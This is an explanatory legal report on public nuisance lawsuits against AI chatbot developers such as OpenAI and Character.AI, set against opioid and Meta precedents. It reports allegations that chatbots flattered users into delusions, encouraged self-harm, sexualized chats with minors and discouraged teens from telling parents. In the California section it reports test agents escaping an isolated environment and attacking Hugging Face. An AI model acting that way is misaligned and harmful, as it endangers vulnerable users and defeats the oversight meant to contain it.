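# Public nuisance lawsuits over mental-health harm from AI companions

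## AI companions, the harms alleged and who has sued

In public nuisance lawsuits over AI companions, governments try to hold chatbot developers responsible for mental-health harm across a whole population. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public holds in common, such as the right to clean air or open roads. A government that proves one can ask a court to order the defendant to stop the conduct and pay to repair its effects. States, counties and cities in the United States used the claim against opioid makers, distributors and pharmacies. In August 2026 a New Mexico court applied it to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over the mental health of young people. By then Florida had brought a nuisance claim against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The claim is new to chatbot litigation, most of which rests on other law.

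### What AI companions are and who uses them

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person uses for company, emotional support or role play. Some companies build products for that purpose. Character.AI, which Character Technologies released in September 2022, lets people create and talk to "characters", including versions of celebrities and cartoon figures. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a third-party statistics site's figure of more than 20 million monthly active users.

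General assistants become companions when people use them that way. The same person may ask ChatGPT for help with a tax form and, later that night, for comfort. Florida argues that OpenAI's design invites the second use. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites a memory feature, introduced in 2024 and switched on by default, that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Florida alleges that the feature simulates a personal connection and keeps users engaged for longer.

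The Florida Attorney General also alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands under 13. Those figures cover all uses of the chatbot, so they don't show how many people use it for companionship.

OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Some of those teenagers may also use ChatGPT for company. The average also gives little information about the heaviest users, and the lawsuits mostly concern people whose use was far from average.

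### The harms alleged

The most serious allegation, and one of the earliest, is that AI companions encourage self-harm. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), her central allegation is that the company's chatbots reinforced the boy's suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam.

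In a more recent case, the alleged encouragement was indirect. Charbel Habib, who lives in Lebanon, is suing over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib says the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Habib believes those conversations persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. If that account is right, no single message might look dangerous on its own, and a filter that searches for explicit talk of suicide could miss the whole exchange.

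Other plaintiffs allege that chatbots reinforced users' delusions through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user even when the user is wrong or in danger. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven "AI Delusional Disorder" Cases* (2025) presents seven suits against OpenAI, some brought by bereaved families and others by people who survived a delusional episode. The survivors allege involuntary commitment, damaged professional reputations and debt. In all seven suits, the plaintiffs blame GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, most plaintiffs allege that the company launched the model despite internal warnings about its sycophancy, and that it compressed months of safety testing into a week to beat Google to market. If plaintiffs can prove the warnings existed, they will have evidence that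 OpenAI knew of the risk, even if they cannot prove that the model caused the harm.

Emotional dependence is harder to tie to a date or an event. Eight states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use by children". Unlike a death, dependence leaves no official record, and most people who experience it will never sue. A state suing on the public's behalf therefore has more reason to allege it than a private lawyer does.

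The allegations of sexualized talk with minors centre on Character.AI. Kentucky alleges that the company's chatbots made unwanted sexual remarks to children and engaged them in sexual role play, and that some characters copied figures from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. The company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Kentucky says children can get around the restriction by entering a false birthdate.

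Finally, Kentucky and Illinois both object to characters that presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Kentucky alleges that these characters gave minors mental-health advice. Unlike the other allegations, a state can prove this one from the text of a conversation, without showing how the conversation affected the user's mind.

The state complaints cover more than mental health. Florida's attorney general also blames ChatGPT for helping mass shooters, eroding critical thinking and collecting children's data, and the eight states also cite bad medical and tax advice. Judges in these cases will have to decide which of the harms belong together in one claim.

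### The lawsuits

Families sued first, and their suits have multiplied quickly. NJBIZ counted roughly a dozen against OpenAI in April 2026, and WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reported more than 20 in June. California's courts have grouped many of the suits as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which puts similar cases from different counties before one judge for pretrial work while each family keeps its own claim. By 1 December, that proceeding alone included 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The first seven suits from the Tech Justice Law Project and its partner, the Social Media Victims Law Center, combined wrongful death claims with product liability, negligence and consumer protection claims, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman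 face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

State governments followed in 2026. The table sets out the main cases as of early December.

| Suit | Filed | Court | Claims | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Federal court, Orlando, Florida | Wrongful death, product liability, negligence, deceptive practices | Judge let most claims proceed in May 2025; parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
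| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | San Francisco Superior Court | Wrongful death, product liability, negligence, unfair competition | No judgment reported |
| Proceeding No. 5431 (families and users v. OpenAI) | 2025 onward | California state court, San Francisco | Wrongful death, product liability, negligence, consumer protection | Pending; 33 suits |
| Kentucky v. Character Technologies | 8 January 2026 | Franklin Circuit Court | Consumer protection; five counts in all | No ruling reported; company in bankruptcy |
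| Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies | May 2026 | Commonwealth Court | Unlicensed practice of medicine | No ruling reported; company in bankruptcy |
| Florida v. OpenAI | 1 June 2026 | Circuit court, Highlands County | **Public nuisance**, consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud | Pending |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | One state court in each state | Chiefly consumer protection | Pending |
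| Texas v. OpenAI | 23 October 2026 | District court, Collin County | Consumer protection, children's online safety | Pending |

British Columbia filed its own case in September 2026. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's nuisance statute and other laws, but over a cyberattack by AI agents, not companionship.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts in the complaint: one of public nuisance, one of fraudulent misrepresentation, two of negligence, two of product liability and four of unfair and deceptive trade practices. The state wants the court to find that the marketing, promotion, sale and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida is a nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. It also wants to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive,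 personally liable. Florida expressly disclaims any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

The eight October suits came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states filed separately but shared counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The main charge is that OpenAI promised safety it did not deliver. Montana also relies on state privacy law, and Iowa adds a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI responded by pointing to its existing protections for minors and, as Levy reported, said it wanted policies that bind the whole industry, "not just one company".

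Texas's case is narrower still and includes no nuisance claim. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) lists two counts, one under the state's deceptive trade practices act and one under its children's online safety act. The politics are harder to ignore in Texas than elsewhere. Klibanoff (2026) notes in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, is backing Attorney General Ken Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. OpenAI has an obvious reason to raise this, but it does not make the allegations false.

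Kentucky's suit faces a different difficulty because the company it is suing has filed for bankruptcy. The suit names Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and seeks $2,000 for each willful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). The company filed on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a business keep operating under court protection while it reorganizes or sells itself. Its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney, which had earlier demanded that Character.AI remove its characters, agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property.

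A bankruptcy filing normally freezes private lawsuits against the debtor. Federal law exempts governments that are enforcing their police or regulatory powers, so a state can generally still seek an injunction and a penalty judgment. It must collect any money through the bankruptcy, alongside other creditors. The freeze does not ordinarily protect founders whom a state has sued personally.

Forty attorneys general filed a notice in Character.AI's bankruptcy on 14 October. The Illinois Attorney General said they were worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors' access. By late November, states were also trying to stop the company from auctioning its users' chat histories, which officials said include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*).

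### Who may sue, and for what

An injured person, or the family of someone who has died, sues over their own loss, usually seeking damages for negligence, product liability or wrongful death. These families rarely rely on public nuisance because a private person bringing that claim must show an injury different in kind from the public's. A city or school district sues to recover what the harm has cost it, such as spending on counselors or emergency services, and in many states it can also ask a court to end a nuisance within its borders.

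An attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, has the widest choice of claims. Kentucky's attorney general sues in the state's "sovereign and parens patriae capacity"; parens patriae means that the state acts as guardian of its people. Consumer protection statutes let attorneys general seek civil penalties and injunctions without proving that any particular user fell ill. Florida's statute allows up to $10,000 for each willful violation. Public nuisance adds abatement, an order to end the nuisance and repair its continuing effects. That remedy explains much of the claim's appeal to a state, because penalties punish past conduct and do not by themselves pay for anyone's treatment.

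A state is also not bound by the contract that users accept when they sign up. In September 2025 a Texas mother, testifying as Jane Doe before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee, said Character.AI had forced her family's claim into arbitration, a private process that replaces a court and jury. She said the company relied on terms her son had accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Character.AI has disputed asserting that limit in her case. A family facing such terms may spend months arguing over whether its claim belongs in court or arbitration before anyone considers what the chatbot did.

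An arbitration clause between a company and its user does not bind an attorney general, who never agreed to it. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), an employee had signed an arbitration agreement with the restaurant chain. The US Supreme Court held that the federal agency enforcing employment discrimination law could still sue the employer in court, even for money that would go to that employee, because the agency was not a party to the agreement. The same reasoning applies to a state that sues over chatbots. It also applies to the liability cap, since a limit on what a company owes its user does not limit what it owes the state. In Florida, a single willful violation could cost OpenAI $10,000, compared with the $100 that the mother described.

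## What public nuisance means and how states plead it against OpenAI

### The definition and its tests

Most American courts start from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. Section 821B defines a public nuisance as "an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". A state has to prove that the harm affected a right everyone shares and that the interference was unreasonable.

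The Restatement lists three circumstances that can make an interference unreasonable:

- the conduct interferes significantly with public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience;
- a statute, ordinance or regulation forbids it;
- the conduct is continuing or has a long-lasting effect, and the defendant knows or has reason to know that it significantly affects the public right.

A court may rely on any of the three grounds, and a state suing a chatbot developer would probably argue all of them. It could cite suicides as harm to public health, a consumer protection statute as the law that forbids the conduct, and warnings from the company's staff as proof that the company knew of the danger. OpenAI could answer that a court should weigh the harm against the usefulness of a product that most people use without injury.

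None of the three helps a state that cannot identify a public right. Suppose a company sells a faulty heater that burns hundreds of customers and breaks a safety regulation. The conduct is harmful and illegal, but the right not to be burned belongs to each customer individually. OpenAI can argue that a conversation between one person and a chatbot is closer to the heater case than to a blocked road, and this is probably the hardest objection the states face.

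### From blocked highways to state statutes

The broad definition is fairly recent. In medieval England a public nuisance was a crime, and the earliest cases concerned people who encroached on the king's land or blocked his highway. The crown later prosecuted people who interfered with a public market or whose lime pit sent smoke over a whole town. In 1535 a judge named Fitzherbert argued that a private person should sometimes be able to sue too. His example was a rider who is hurt falling at night into a trench that someone has dug across the road, while other travelers only lose time. American courts still require a private plaintiff to show a special injury of this kind.

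American states adopted the offense into their statutes. In the nineteenth century, officials used it against slaughterhouses, tanneries, gunpowder stores and saloons. California adopted a general definition in its Civil Code of 1872. Under that definition, anything "injurious to health" can be a nuisance, and it is a public one if it affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons" at the same time. Florida's section 823.01 makes it a misdemeanor to maintain a nuisance that tends to annoy the community or injure the health of citizens in general.

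An early draft of the Restatement limited public nuisance to criminal interference with a public right. Environmental lawyers objected because much pollution broke no criminal law, and the American Law Institute made illegality one ground among several. Without that change, it would be harder to bring a nuisance claim over a product that is legal to sell, such as a painkiller or a chatbot.

### How it differs from other claims

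| Claim | Who can sue | What the plaintiff must prove | What the plaintiff can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance | A state, often a city or county; a private person only with a special injury | An unreasonable interference with a public right, and the defendant's part in causing it | An order to end the nuisance and pay to repair its continuing effects; in some cases damages |
| Private nuisance | Someone who owns or occupies land | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the use of that land | Damages, an injunction |
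| Negligence | An injured person or their family; sometimes a government, for its own losses | A duty of care, a breach of it, and an injury that the breach caused | Damages |
| Product liability | A person whom a product injured, or their family | A defect or a missing warning, and an injury that it caused | Damages |
| Consumer protection | An attorney general; in many states consumers too | An unfair or deceptive practice | Civil penalties, an injunction, refunds |

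Private nuisance has little in common with public nuisance except the name. It covers interference with the use of land, and nobody in the chatbot cases alleges that ChatGPT has caused any.

Florida's other claims against OpenAI overlap with its nuisance claim and rest on the same facts. To win on defective design, the Florida Attorney General must show, for example, that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm, or that a safer design was feasible. The fraud count depends on people having relied on assurances such as "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". For negligence, the state alleges that OpenAI tested ChatGPT inadequately and failed to warn of its risks. Each of these claims depends on a particular product feature, statement or lapse and the injury that followed from it, while a nuisance claim concerns the condition of the public as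 a whole.

New Mexico sued Meta under both the state's consumer protection statute and public nuisance law, and the court split the case in two. A jury heard the consumer protection claim first, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). To count violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 had used Meta's platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had known. They found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in all.

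A judge then heard the nuisance claim without a jury. The court had largely kept evidence of statewide harm out of the first phase to avoid confusing the jurors, but that evidence was central to the second. The judge considered trends in depression and suicide among New Mexico's teenagers, and testimony that children in crisis were sleeping in emergency room hallways while they waited for a psychiatric bed. New Mexico had to show that the crisis existed and that Meta's platforms were a cause of it, but not which of those children Meta had harmed. A state needs more than a few shocking chat logs to show a crisis and its cause.

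Abatement is also forward-looking. New Mexico's shortage of psychiatric beds would remain even if Meta redesigned its apps tomorrow, so a state has reason to seek money for treatment as well as an order to change the product.

A government may also be able to avoid arguing about negligence. Under the Restatement, a defendant can be liable for intentionally interfering with a public right, and the interference counts as intentional if a company knows that harm is substantially certain to follow from what it is doing, even if it doesn't want to cause harm. A state with good evidence of that knowledge need not prove what a reasonably careful developer would have done. If the interference was unintentional, the state generally has to show negligence, recklessness or an abnormally dangerous activity. States can use this advantage in many jurisdictions, but it depends on what the company's internal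 documents contain.

A public nuisance claim raises disputes that a consumer protection claim avoids. The state must establish a public right and may have to show that the defendant controlled the source of the harm. In some states, a product liability statute displaces the claim.

### Florida's nuisance count

Public nuisance is the last of the ten counts in Florida's complaint against OpenAI and is eleven paragraphs long. The Florida Attorney General's Office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, describes deceptive practices and damages but does not mention nuisance.

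Florida's public nuisance claim opens with a looser definition than the Restatement's: "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". This omits the public right and the requirement that the interference be unreasonable, but the state adds both a little later. It identifies the right as "the right to public health, safety, and peace in communities throughout Florida". Florida alleges that OpenAI acted unreasonably because the company marketed and maintained ChatGPT without reasonable care and failed to warn of risks it knew about.

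Florida's public nuisance count incorporates everything in its other nine counts, from children's data to defective design. Florida also alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT's design would create a nuisance by encouraging self-harm, violence, eating disorders, "AI addiction" and cognitive decline, particularly among teenagers.

Florida bases its nuisance claim on a lack of reasonable care, so it gives up much of the advantage of not having to prove negligence. A judge who dismissed most of the other counts might also ask what unreasonable conduct was left to support the nuisance claim. But if Florida proves that OpenAI broke the state's deceptive practices statute, it will have shown that some of the conduct was illegal, which is one of the Restatement's grounds for finding an interference unreasonable.

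Florida relies on surveys as well as individual deaths to show that the harm is widespread. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade site for marketers, the complaint cites a Florida Atlantic University study of teenagers who use AI chatbots. About 13% said they had received suicidal messages, 15% that a chatbot had encouraged risky behavior or self-harm, and 23% that they had felt manipulated. These figures help show that a considerable number of people are affected, but they cover chatbots in general, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from ChatGPT.

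The statutes may also give Florida trouble. The state sues under section 60.05, which lets the attorney general ask a court to stop nuisances as defined in section 823.05. That definition mainly concerns buildings, booths, tents and other places. In *Orlando Sports Stadium v. State* (1972), Florida's Supreme Court let a nuisance suit proceed against an arena over drug use at its rock concerts, but a chatbot that people use in their bedrooms is harder to fit within the definition. Florida also pleads common-law nuisance, which doesn't require a place and may be the safer basis.

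Florida asks for money and an injunction to end the nuisance and prevent further harm. It also wants money for the economic costs the nuisance has imposed on the state, its residents and its communities, which looks more like damages than abatement. The injunction request includes surprisingly little about ChatGPT's design. Florida lists specific requirements for collecting data from children under 13 and wants OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them, but it does not explicitly ask for changes to the memory feature or to sycophantic replies. Yet if the sale of ChatGPT in Florida is itself a nuisance, as the state wants the court to find, the literal way to abate it would be to stop offering ChatGPT there. A judge is unlikely to go that far, so Florida will eventually have to explain which features it wants changed.

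### California's nuisance count

California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns a different kind of harm. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report on the complaint, says the state alleges that around 700 agents took roughly 17,600 hostile actions.

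The state sues under its Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code. Section 3494 authorizes public bodies to abate a public nuisance but does not define one, so the definition comes from the 1872 provisions on health and on communities or considerable numbers of people. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about gang activity in a San Jose neighborhood, the California Supreme Court drew on the Restatement and required that an interference be substantial and unreasonable.

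The shared interest in California's case is the safe use of connected computers. The attorney general describes a threat to "any computer or network connected to the internet" and argues that governments, businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. In his view, this risk to infrastructure, institutions and the public makes OpenAI a nuisance, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

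California describes OpenAI's conduct more precisely than Florida does. It alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes these protections while experimenting with and training its models", and that the company tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight and in a flawed environment. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, OpenAI will have difficulty presenting the July attack as a freak event.

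California wants a court to order abatement, issue an injunction, make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The complaint's title does not list damages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out his company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since July. Being singled out is a weak defense to a nuisance claim, since a polluter isn't excused because other factories also pollute. The stronger safeguards may matter more, because a judge could conclude that there is less left to abate.

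### Which claim is closer to the tradition

California's claim fits the classic definition better. The people it describes as being at risk may never have opened ChatGPT, and they can't escape the danger by closing an app. They are much like townspeople living beside a gunpowder store, who risk an explosion whether or not they buy gunpowder. The danger also comes from agents OpenAI was running itself, so the company has little room to blame a customer's choices.

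The claim is weakest on the harm that has already happened, because an attack on the servers of a single company, Hugging Face, would normally be grounds for that company's own lawsuit. California has to persuade a court that the real injury is the continuing exposure of everyone else. The state alleges that other agents attacked code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding health information, which supports that argument. The short length of OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models also helps. According to Headwaters Wire, it lasted only from 25 September to 1 October. But courts are cautious about enjoining harm that may never occur, and California will need evidence that another escape is likely.

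The harms Florida alleges are grave, and some are beyond repair, but most of them reached people through conversations they chose to have. The exception is violence against bystanders. Florida alleges that the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025 had exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT beforehand, some of them about his gun and when the student union was busiest. The people he shot were members of the public in a public place, so the allegations about violence are closer to older public nuisance cases than the allegations about AI companions are. The companion allegations require a court to treat the mental health of many separate users as a matter of public health.

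A win for California would help Florida by showing that a court is willing to apply nuisance law to an AI developer, but it would not settle whether dependence, delusion or suicidal thinking among a chatbot's own users can count as a public nuisance.

### The eight October suits

Accounts of the eight state suits filed on 14 October report no nuisance claim. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes alleged violations of state consumer protection laws. Bernard and Hendrix mention additional claims in Montana and Iowa, which concern privacy and agent testing. Reporters could have overlooked a nuisance claim in one of the complaints, but none of the relief they describe depends on one.

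Xinhua reports that the eight states want court orders requiring OpenAI to modify how ChatGPT works and strengthen protections for users, along with civil penalties and damages. Some of their demands would also hold back work on self-improving AI models until a developer can show that such models are aligned with human values. A state can evidently seek changes to a chatbot, and even to a company's research, under consumer protection law alone. Because these states did not plead nuisance, they don't have to prove a public right, but they also give up the most direct route to a fund for treating people already harmed.

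## How nuisance suits fared against opioid companies and Meta

Before any state used nuisance law against an AI developer, thousands of local governments had used it against the companies that made, shipped and dispensed prescription opioids. The governments won several trials and lost two of the most important appeals, but the companies agreed to pay them and the states more than $50 billion. The closest precedent so far for a claim about chatbots and mental health is the nuisance judgment New Mexico later won against Meta.

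### The theory against the opioid industry

The governments described a chain of companies, with manufacturers such as Purdue Pharma at the top. Purdue began selling the painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and told doctors that few patients would become addicted. Manufacturers also promoted the idea of "pseudoaddiction", that a patient who begged for more pills might only have untreated pain and need a higher dose. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and patients about the drug's risks.

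Governments next sued the distributors McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora), alleging that they shipped suspicious orders. Federal rules require drug wholesalers to watch for such orders, meaning those of unusual size, frequency or pattern, and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Over eight years, distributors sent about 81 million opioid doses to Cabell County, West Virginia, which had fewer than 100,000 residents.

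Pharmacies were the last link in the opioid supply chain. Pharmacists share doctors' responsibility for making sure that a prescription has a legitimate medical purpose. The plaintiffs alleged that the big chains ignored warning signs, such as customers who drove long distances and paid cash, and gave their staff too little time to check prescriptions.

Cities and counties said the opioid epidemic had forced them to pay for more ambulance calls, addiction treatment, jails and foster care. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counts nearly 645,000 opioid overdose deaths from 1999 to 2021, many of them from heroin and illegal fentanyl.

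Patients who sued opioid companies for their own injuries had mostly lost. The companies blamed the patient for misusing the drug, or the doctor for prescribing it. A government suing over a nuisance could avoid those arguments because it was not asking a court to decide what caused any one person's addiction. States have the same reason to use the claim against a chatbot developer, who can point to a user's earlier depression or a false birthdate. The chain of causation is also much shorter for chatbots, because no doctor or pharmacist comes between the company and the user.

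### The court record

| Case | First result | Sum | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson | Judge ruled for the state, August 2019 | $572 million, corrected to $465 million | Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed in November 2021; the company owed nothing |
| Lake and Trumbull Counties, Ohio v. CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | Jury found for the counties, November 2021 | $650.6 million over 15 years, set by a judge in August 2022 | Ohio Supreme Court rejected the legal basis of the claim in December 2024 |
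| Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia v. three distributors | Judge ruled for the companies, July 2022 | None; the plaintiffs wanted about $2.5 billion | Federal appeals court reversed in October 2025 and sent the case back |
| San Francisco v. Walgreens | Judge ruled for the city, August 2022 | Left for a later trial | Walgreens settled for $230 million in May 2023 |
| New York State, Nassau and Suffolk Counties v. Teva | Jury found for the plaintiffs, December 2021 | Left for a later trial | Teva settled in November 2022 for up to $523 million |
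| Baltimore v. McKesson and Cencora | Jury found for the city, November 2024 | $266 million | Judge cut the award to about $52 million in 2025 |

State supreme courts undid the two largest awards. Oklahoma's court held 5–1 that selling a lawful product did not violate a public right. Ohio's court held that the state's product liability statute had replaced nuisance claims over products. Both rulings are on state law, so they don't bind judges in Florida or California, but OpenAI's lawyers will cite them.

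Oklahoma had asked for about $17 billion over 30 years, but Judge Thad Balkman awarded the cost of only one year of abatement because he thought the state had not proved that it would need more. He also put the cost of one program for newborns at about $107 million instead of about $107,000, which is why the total later fell. Purdue and Teva had settled with Oklahoma before the trial for $270 million and $85 million. Johnson & Johnson, the only company to go to trial, ended up paying nothing under the state's suit.

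In the Huntington case, by contrast, a federal appeals court ruled for the local governments. The trial judge, David Faber, had held that West Virginia's nuisance law did not cover the sale of opioids and that doctors' prescriptions, not the distributors, had driven the volume of pills. The appeals court asked West Virginia's highest court to settle the question of state law, but that court declined, so the federal judges decided it themselves. They also accepted that a court can make a defendant pay for abatement in advance, which matters outside West Virginia. When the New Mexico judge in the Meta case wanted to create an abatement fund, he could find no decision from his own state that had done so, and he relied partly on the Huntington ruling.

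Baltimore won less from its jury trial than it had collected in settlements. The city stayed out of the national opioid settlements and collected about $400 million from other companies before its trial. The jury then awarded $266 million against the two remaining distributors, and the city asked for another $5.2 billion in abatement. The judge denied that request and told the city to accept a smaller damages award or retry the damages question.

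Governments also lost some cases outright. In November 2021 a California judge ruled for four groups of manufacturers against three counties and the city of Oakland, which had sought as much as $50 billion. He found that the governments had not proved how many of the extra prescriptions were medically inappropriate. A state suing over chatbots could face a similar problem, since not every long or emotional conversation with one does harm.

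### What the companies paid anyway

| Company | Deal announced | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen | July 2021 | Up to $21 billion |
| Johnson & Johnson | July 2021 | Up to $5 billion |
| Teva | 2022 | Up to $4.25 billion |
| Allergan | 2022 | Up to $2.37 billion |
| CVS | November 2022 | About $5 billion |
| Walgreens | November 2022 | About $5.7 billion |
| Walmart | November 2022 | About $3.1 billion |
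| Purdue and its owners, the Sackler family | January 2025 | About $7.4 billion |

These deals total almost $54 billion. The three awards from judges and juries in the cases above total less than $1.4 billion, and most of that never reached the plaintiffs.

Purdue's deal took the longest. The company filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, and its first plan shielded the Sacklers from future opioid suits, even by people who had not agreed to the plan. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that bankruptcy law does not allow this. The family then offered more money, and a judge approved a new plan in November 2025. Under *Harrington*, Character.AI's founders, whom Kentucky has sued personally, could not use a company bankruptcy to escape claims unless the claimants consented.

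Before the opioid cases, public nuisance had already been a secondary claim in lawsuits that ended in large settlements. Mississippi included it when it sued the tobacco companies in 1994 to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Other states followed, and in 1997 a federal judge in Texas dismissed that state's nuisance claim. The tobacco companies settled with 46 states in November 1998 for about $206 billion over 25 years, before any appeals court had approved the nuisance theory. The e-cigarette maker JUUL Labs similarly settled after governments accused it of marketing to teenagers. It agreed to pay about $438 million to one group of states in 2022 and $462 million to another in 2023, and it also settled thousands of suits by families, school districts and local governments.

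### Why the companies settled

The simplest reason opioid companies settled even after winning in court is the number of plaintiffs. More than 3,000 governments sued, most of them in federal court, where Judge Dan Polster in Cleveland managed the cases together. Nuisance is a matter of state law, so a company that won in one state still had to defend itself in the others. In July 2022, the drug distributors defeated Huntington and Cabell County in the only court that had tried the issue in West Virginia. Within weeks, they agreed to pay $400 million to the state's other cities and counties.

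The appeal rulings also came too late to help the defendants. Johnson & Johnson and the distributors announced their national deal in July 2021, four months before the Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled. The pharmacy chains settled in November 2022, and the Ohio Supreme Court rejected the claim two years later. A company that expects to win on appeal still faces years of new trials before the ruling.

Test trials helped both sides estimate what a settlement would cost. Judge Polster said at his first hearing that he wanted the litigation to do something about the opioid crisis, and he chose a few counties to go first. Two Ohio counties, Cuyahoga and Summit, settled with four companies for about $260 million on the morning their trial was due to open in October 2019. Polster later ordered the pharmacy chains to pay Lake and Trumbull Counties $650.6 million, or about $1,500 per resident. At that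 rate, a nationwide award would have cost the chains roughly half a trillion dollars. No court was likely to order that much, but three companies settled within a few months of the award.

Other claims added to the pressure to settle. Most of the plaintiffs also alleged deceptive marketing, negligence or racketeering, and the federal government could seek penalties for each breach of the drug laws. A company that defeated the nuisance claim would still have had to fight the others, whereas a settlement could end nearly all of them.

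Investors usually prefer a known cost to an open-ended one. Johnson & Johnson's shares rose after the Oklahoma judgment in 2019 because investors had feared a much larger sum. The distributors are paying their $21 billion over 18 years, a little over $1 billion a year for three companies with combined revenue of more than $500 billion. Weaker companies could not absorb the cost so easily. Mallinckrodt, a manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy twice and cut its promised opioid payments by $1 billion the second time.

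OpenAI faces less of this pressure for now. Ten states (Florida, Texas and the October group) are suing it over harm to ChatGPT's users, but only Florida has pleaded nuisance. Few plaintiffs in the chatbot cases are school districts or cities, which made up most of the opioid plaintiffs. If they file in large numbers, OpenAI will have more reason to settle, even if it still has good arguments against the nuisance claim.

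### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's suit against Meta was the first in which a court held that a social media company had created a public nuisance. The state hired Motley Rice, a private law firm that had helped lead the tobacco and opioid litigation, and filed in December 2023.

Within two weeks, Meta moved the case to federal court, arguing that the suit raised questions of federal law, but the case returned to Santa Fe. Meta then argued that Section 230 barred the suit. That federal statute protects online services from liability for what other people post. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the court rejected that defense in May 2024. In June, the court also rejected Meta's argument that New Mexico's courts had no jurisdiction over the company. The case was then less than seven months old, but the state waited almost two more years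 for a trial.

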